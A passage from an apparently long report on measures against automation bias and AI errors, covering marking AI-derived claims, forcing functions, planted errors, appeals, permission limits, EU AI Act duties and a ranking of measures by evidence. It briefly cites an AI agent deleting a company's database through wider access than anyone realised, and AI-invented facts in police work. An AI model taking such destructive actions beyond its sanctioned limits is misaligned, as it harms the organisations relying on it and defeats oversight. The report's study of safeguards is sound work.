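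The argument for marking is good, but the evidence is mostly indirect. A notice on the cover that AI helped to prepare a document is much less useful than a mark on each claim, because readers can't tell from it which lines to check. Such a notice resembles the general warnings that had weak effects in Blanchard and colleagues' review. People who use AI without authorisation would probably leave out both.

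When an AI system is unsure of an answer, the record of its doubt should include more than a confidence score. Xia and colleagues give the example of an employee who asks an AI system whether she may approve an exception for a contractor's laptop. The system finds rules for employees but little about contractors. Under their scheme, a useful record would include what the doubt concerns (here, the missing contractor rules), whose doubt it is, who has to act on it, and what they should use it for, such as deciding whether to send the question to a person. A confidence score of 60% alone would leave all of that out. The scheme describes what to record, but Xia and colleagues have not tested whether it prevents errors.

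None of this helps unless somebody opens the sources. At five minutes each, checking the 492 footnotes in the ENISA report would take 41 hours. Confirming only that each source exists might take about eight hours, but would miss real sources that don't support the point they're cited for. Neither check would find an omission such as the hot-water interval, which a checker can find only by starting from the manual.

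The British Home Office has made checks of roughly this kind on an AI tool that summarises asylum interviews for the officials who decide claims. Drawing on documents that the campaign group Open Rights Group obtained, Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that 45 of the 203 summaries the department had checked failed. If the sample was random, the true failure rate was probably between 16% and 28%. The Home Office has not published its marking form, so it is hard to tell how many failures were serious.

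The tool went into use in April 2026. Claimants may correct the record of their interview, but they never see the summary. They are the most likely to notice omissions in it and have the strongest reason to read it carefully. Showing it to them would take the Home Office some time and require translation, but it would add a check by someone who knows the facts.

### Reviewers who look for themselves

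A reviewer is independent if she reaches her own conclusion before she sees the author's. In the factory, she would look up the pump's interval in the manual and write it down before looking at the schedule. This adds a good deal of work, and reviewers may not do it even when their organisation asks them to.

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In a 2021 study, Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses at a children's hospital, where the rules required a double check for 3,563 of the doses observed. The nurses checked only 36 of those doses independently. Usually one nurse told the other what to expect, and the second nurse confirmed it. The double-checked doses did not have significantly fewer errors than those that nurses had checked alone or incompletely. Because so few of the checks were independent, this result is hardly evidence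 against independent checks.

Reviewers can check more of the dangerous items without spending more time if they start with the riskiest. The reviewer with 60 items a day had time to compare ten of them with their sources. If ten of the 60 could injure someone and she picks her ten at random, she will check fewer than two of the dangerous ones on average. If she starts with the dangerous ones, she can check all ten. Recognising them is difficult because she has to sort items by the harm an error would cause, regardless of how hard they look.

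Instructions to send "complex cases" to a person have the same weakness, because somebody still has to decide which cases are complex. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, suggest naming the missing fact instead. To find it, an organisation compares a case where a rule worked with a similar case where it failed. Replacing seals at 4,000 hours worked on the cold-water pumps but failed on the hot-water pump, so the relevant fact is the water temperature. The factory can then tell its AI system to pass an item to an engineer whenever the record doesn't give the temperature, and the engineer knows what to find out. Li and Zhao have not tested this method. It also relies on failures that people remember and are willing to describe, so it may do little to prevent the first burst seal.

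Some organisations also ask the approver to write down why she accepted a document. Modest experimental evidence supports this. In a flight-simulation experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students showed less automation bias when held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. However, lawyers are accountable for their filings, and hundreds have cited invented cases in them. A written reason can also become a stock phrase that the approver pastes every time, or that an AI writes for her. A requirement to name the page she compared is harder to satisfy with a stock phrase, because a colleague can check that page.

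### Explanations and forced thought

The explanations that many products give to help users notice bad recommendations can instead make people more likely to accept a recommendation even when it is wrong, according to research summarised in *AI Watchdog* (2026). *Who Does What?* cites another finding, that explanations led users to overestimate how often a language model was right.

Across five studies with 731 participants, which *AI Watchdog* also summarises, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. The planner could quickly check a quotation from the pump manual if it came with a page number, but would still have to read the manual to check a fluent paragraph on why 4,000 hours is a sensible interval.

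Another approach is to interrupt people before they can accept the AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos made this idea prominent in AI research with a 2021 experiment on such interruptions, which they called cognitive forcing functions. Participants identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and chose a replacement. When the AI was wrong, those who had to decide before seeing its suggestion followed it less often and did better. Some over-reliance remained, and people tended to dislike the designs that reduced it most.

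Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested the order of human judgement and AI assessment more closely. They gave 150 people in Spain testimony about three defendants and asked whether the probability of guilt was high, medium or low. They also showed them assessments from a fictitious AI, which agreed with the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. One group judged each case before seeing the assessment, and the other judged it afterwards.

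| AI's assessment | Correct when people judged before seeing it | Correct when people judged after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (third case) | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Right (both of the first two cases) | 35.1% | 63.2% |

The people who had judged first then saw the AI's assessment and could confirm or change their own judgement. In the third case, only 43.2% of them gave the right answer at this step, compared with 34.2% of the other group at the equivalent step, a difference that could easily be chance. Deciding first had produced better judgements, but most of the advantage disappeared once people saw the wrong advice. Only 25 of the 150 accepted the AI's assessment, while 67 chose "medium", apparently as a compromise between the AI and the witnesses.

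A second experiment, with 260 people and clearer testimony, found a similar effect. When witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who had seen the AI's assessment put the probability of guilt at 28 out of 100 on average, compared with 18 for people who had not yet seen it.

These results suggest that an organisation should record a person's first judgement and send any disagreement with the AI to someone else, instead of letting the same person revise their answer. Agudo and colleagues did not test that arrangement. It would add time to every case, including the many where the AI was right. The table's second row also shows how much people would lose if they ignored good advice.

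Real systems often work in the opposite order. In Catalonia, prison officials see a risk rating from software called RisCanvi, then confirm or change it. According to research that Agudo and colleagues cite, officials disagree with the software 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures suggest that officials rarely use their option to change a rating. They do not prove automation bias, because most ratings may be low ones that deserve to stand, and a high rating may be reasonable for someone who never reoffends.

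Other prompts have mixed results. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most. *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing functions made automation bias worse.

In a January 2026 paper, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues gave 214 people five writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. They had put errors into three of the five. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. The assumptions group accepted flawed drafts least often, and the what-if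 group accepted them most often.

Neither prompt on its own changed over-reliance significantly compared with no prompt, although the abstract presents the assumptions prompt as the most effective. After Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for participants' traits and the task, the odds of a correct judgement with the assumptions prompt were less than half the odds with no prompt. The raw results had pointed the other way, so the prompt's benefit is unproven. Participants found the combination of both prompts most helpful, but it did not significantly reduce over-reliance either, so an organisation that chooses prompts by staff preference could easily pick one that does not work.

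### Planted errors and practice

Planting errors shows how many a checker catches. Airports have done this for decades with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. The screener marks the suspicious item and learns it was a test, and the software records the result. The method suits work where real threats are rare, because people miss rare things more often. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching cluttered pictures missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

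To estimate how many errors its reviewer misses, the pump factory could plant 50 wrong intervals in the schedules it sends her. If she catches 35, her catch rate is about 70%, though with only 50 tests the true rate could be anywhere from 57% to 83%. If she also finds 14 real errors, there were probably about 20 in total and she missed about six, which the factory couldn't have estimated from the 14 alone.

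The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If the planted errors are all obvious and she catches 90% of them, the factory will conclude that she has missed one or two real errors, when she may have missed many that look plausible. Somebody also has to remove every planted error before the fitters use the schedule. Airports avoid this problem because the weapon exists only in the picture.

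Planted errors also show people that the system makes mistakes, which may be the more valuable of their two uses. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, students resisted an unreliable model much better if they had learned of its earlier mistakes.

Practice without the system is meant to keep people able to notice its errors. A 2014 study of airline pilots offers some evidence on what to practise. Casner and colleagues had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. Their instrument scanning and hand flying held up fairly well, but many had trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. For the factory, this would mean having planners work out some intervals from the manual themselves, since typing figures into a schedule maintains no useful skill. Work would be slower on those days. Expertise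 is also a limited safeguard, since even the very experienced radiologists in *Augmentation or erosion?* did much worse when given wrong advice.

### Complaints, appeals and outsiders

An organisation that has settled on a belief needs evidence it can't easily explain away. It can get some by counting complaints by system and version instead of answering them one by one. If a benefits tool normally draws two complaints a month, chance alone would produce a month with eight or more about once in 76 years. Eight complaints in a month would be a good reason to examine the tool, even if each one looks weak. Somebody has to collect and sort the complaints centrally, and the count will be too low if people do not know that AI affected their case. The subpostmasters' group action is the clearest example of combining complaints successfully, but the subpostmasters had to combine them themselves.

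An appeal can catch an error only if the person appealing can find out what the decision was based on. In *R v Gibson*, an offender with a 44-month prison sentence sought permission to appeal partly because the prosecution had relied on a victim's statement that a police officer had produced with Copilot. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) quotes the officer's instructions, which asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible" with the goal of achieving "the highest sentence". The court condemned the practice in September 2026. The statement drew on what the victim had said in interview, so someone comparing the two might have found little to object to. The prompt was much stronger evidence, but it was available only because a copy survived.

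Outside investigators can demand evidence that a complainant can't. Police Professional reports that the chief constable of West Midlands Police told inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare its report on the football match, but another interviewee told them that the West Ham fixture came from Copilot. An inspector who relied on the chief constable's answer would have missed this. The Ombudsman made a similar mistake when he accepted what officials told him about Robodebt.

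Investigations are slow even when urgent. The Home Secretary commissioned the police inspection on 31 October 2025 and asked on 27 November for a rapid review of the match. Cooke delivered his preliminary findings on 14 January 2026, ten weeks after the match was played without the visiting fans. Such inspections correct the record and may deter other forces, but they rarely finish in time to help the people affected.

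Someone inside the organisation usually knows about the problem early. Li and Zhao warn that permanent records of failures with names attached can discourage people from describing them honestly. Confidential reporting schemes, such as NASA's for pilots, address this but make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Protecting people who report problems would not have been enough in the Dutch benefits scandal, where Sandra Palmen had warned her superiors in writing. People who raise concerns also need to reach someone outside the chain of command who has to reply.

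### Limits on what the system can do

An agent cannot delete a database it lacks permission to change. This safeguard works no matter how often the agent is wrong or how tired its users are. It fails when the agent's actual permissions are wider than anyone realises, as with the access token at PocketOS, so someone has to review them regularly. Agents with narrow access will also stop more often to ask for help.

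Staged release means using a system on a few cases before many. It limits how many people an undiscovered fault can affect, but small stages give weak evidence of safety. If the first 100 cases contain no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, an organisation would need about 3,000 properly checked cases with no serious error. Any change to the model may mean starting the count again.

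Reversal works only if someone notices the error while it can still be undone. Railway's new delay on deletions suits car rental firms, which will notice a missing database as soon as a customer arrives. But the first sign of the pump error came after 1,500 running hours, or at least two months, so being able to undo the change for a week would not have helped. The factory would have done better to inspect the seal early, before the wrong interval had serious consequences.

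Somebody must also have the authority to stop a system without first proving that it is faulty. *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that police forces in England and Wales paused the use of AI in court statements in June 2026 because of worries about accuracy. *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (Thorne, 2026) describes an instruction to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including preparing such statements. Such an instruction is quick and easy to issue, but it depends on officers obeying it. Blocking the tool on police computers would be harder to get around, although officers could still use their phones.

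### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act makes several of these measures compulsory for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many used in recruitment, public benefits, policing and product safety. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them, and must help those people stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

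Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself, since training did not fully protect the doctors in Pakistan. The requirement that human overseers have authority and a means of stopping the system is more promising. But the organisation largely decides whether they have enough time and evidence to do the job, which was Ben Green's main worry about such rules.

The Act also requires makers to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them, but within ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include major damage to health, property or the environment and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Errors caught in time do not count as serious incidents, so the reports will not provide the missing figures on near misses.

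Most of this is not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment or policing, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. The reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, so it will presumably have little effect before those dates. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

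In England, the police inspectorate made narrower recommendations in its September 2026 report on safety advisory groups, but they are closer to the errors in the football case. Police Professional reports that the inspectorate wants the College of Policing, which sets professional standards, to cover AI in its guidance on managing intelligence. It also wants chief constables to introduce robust quality checks for intelligence reports and risk assessments that AI helped to produce. The UK Resilience Academy, which trains people for emergencies, should publish new guidance by the end of 2026 under which event organisers and members of safety advisory groups declare where they have used AI and always have a person verify the result.

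Declaring AI use might have led someone to look up the West Ham match, if the officer had been willing to declare an unauthorised search. "Human verification" is a vaguer measure, because the intelligence manager's colleagues could have said they had done it just by reading the claim, which they did several times. The new guidance would be more useful if it told reviewers to open a source for every factual statement and record which source they used.

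### The measures ranked by evidence

The list below ranks the measures by how good the evidence is that they stop errors or limit their effects, not by how much harm they could prevent. The order in the middle of the list is a matter of judgement.

| Rank | Measure | Main evidence | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow permissions, delayed deletion and separate backups | They work mechanically, and Railway's backups restored PocketOS's data | Working organisations, in single cases |
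| 2 | Outside investigation with access to records | It exposed Horizon's faults and the invented football match, but after the harm | Working organisations, in single cases |
| 3 | Telling people how accurate the system has been | Feedback cut successful wrong persuasion, and ratings raised doctors' scores | Experiments |
| 4 | Making sources quick to check | Explanations helped only where they made checking easier than solving, in five studies | Experiments |
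| 5 | Abstaining when unsure | Fewer wrong answers in tests of models, but users react differently | Tests of models and one experiment on users |
| 6 | Deciding before seeing the advice | Better first judgements, with most of the gain lost afterwards | Experiments |
| 7 | Planted errors | Long use in airports, but little to show how well they work on AI-written documents | Working organisations in another field |
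| 8 | Independent review and written reasons | Nurses rarely did the independent check, and accountability helped students | A hospital and a laboratory |
| 9 | Prompts that force thought | Results conflict | Experiments |
| 10 | Marks on AI-derived claims, attached doubts, pooled complaints, protection for dissenters and staged release | Arguments and lessons from past failures | Mostly argued for |
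| 11 | Explanations that do not make checking easier | They can increase acceptance of wrong advice | Experiments |

Many organisations could run their own tests of the measures in the lower half. A company with plenty of AI-drafted documents could plant 100 errors in documents for reviewers who follow its usual procedure, and 100 similar errors in documents for reviewers who must name the page they compared. If the new procedure raised the catch rate from 50% to 70%, a test of that size would detect the difference about five times in six.
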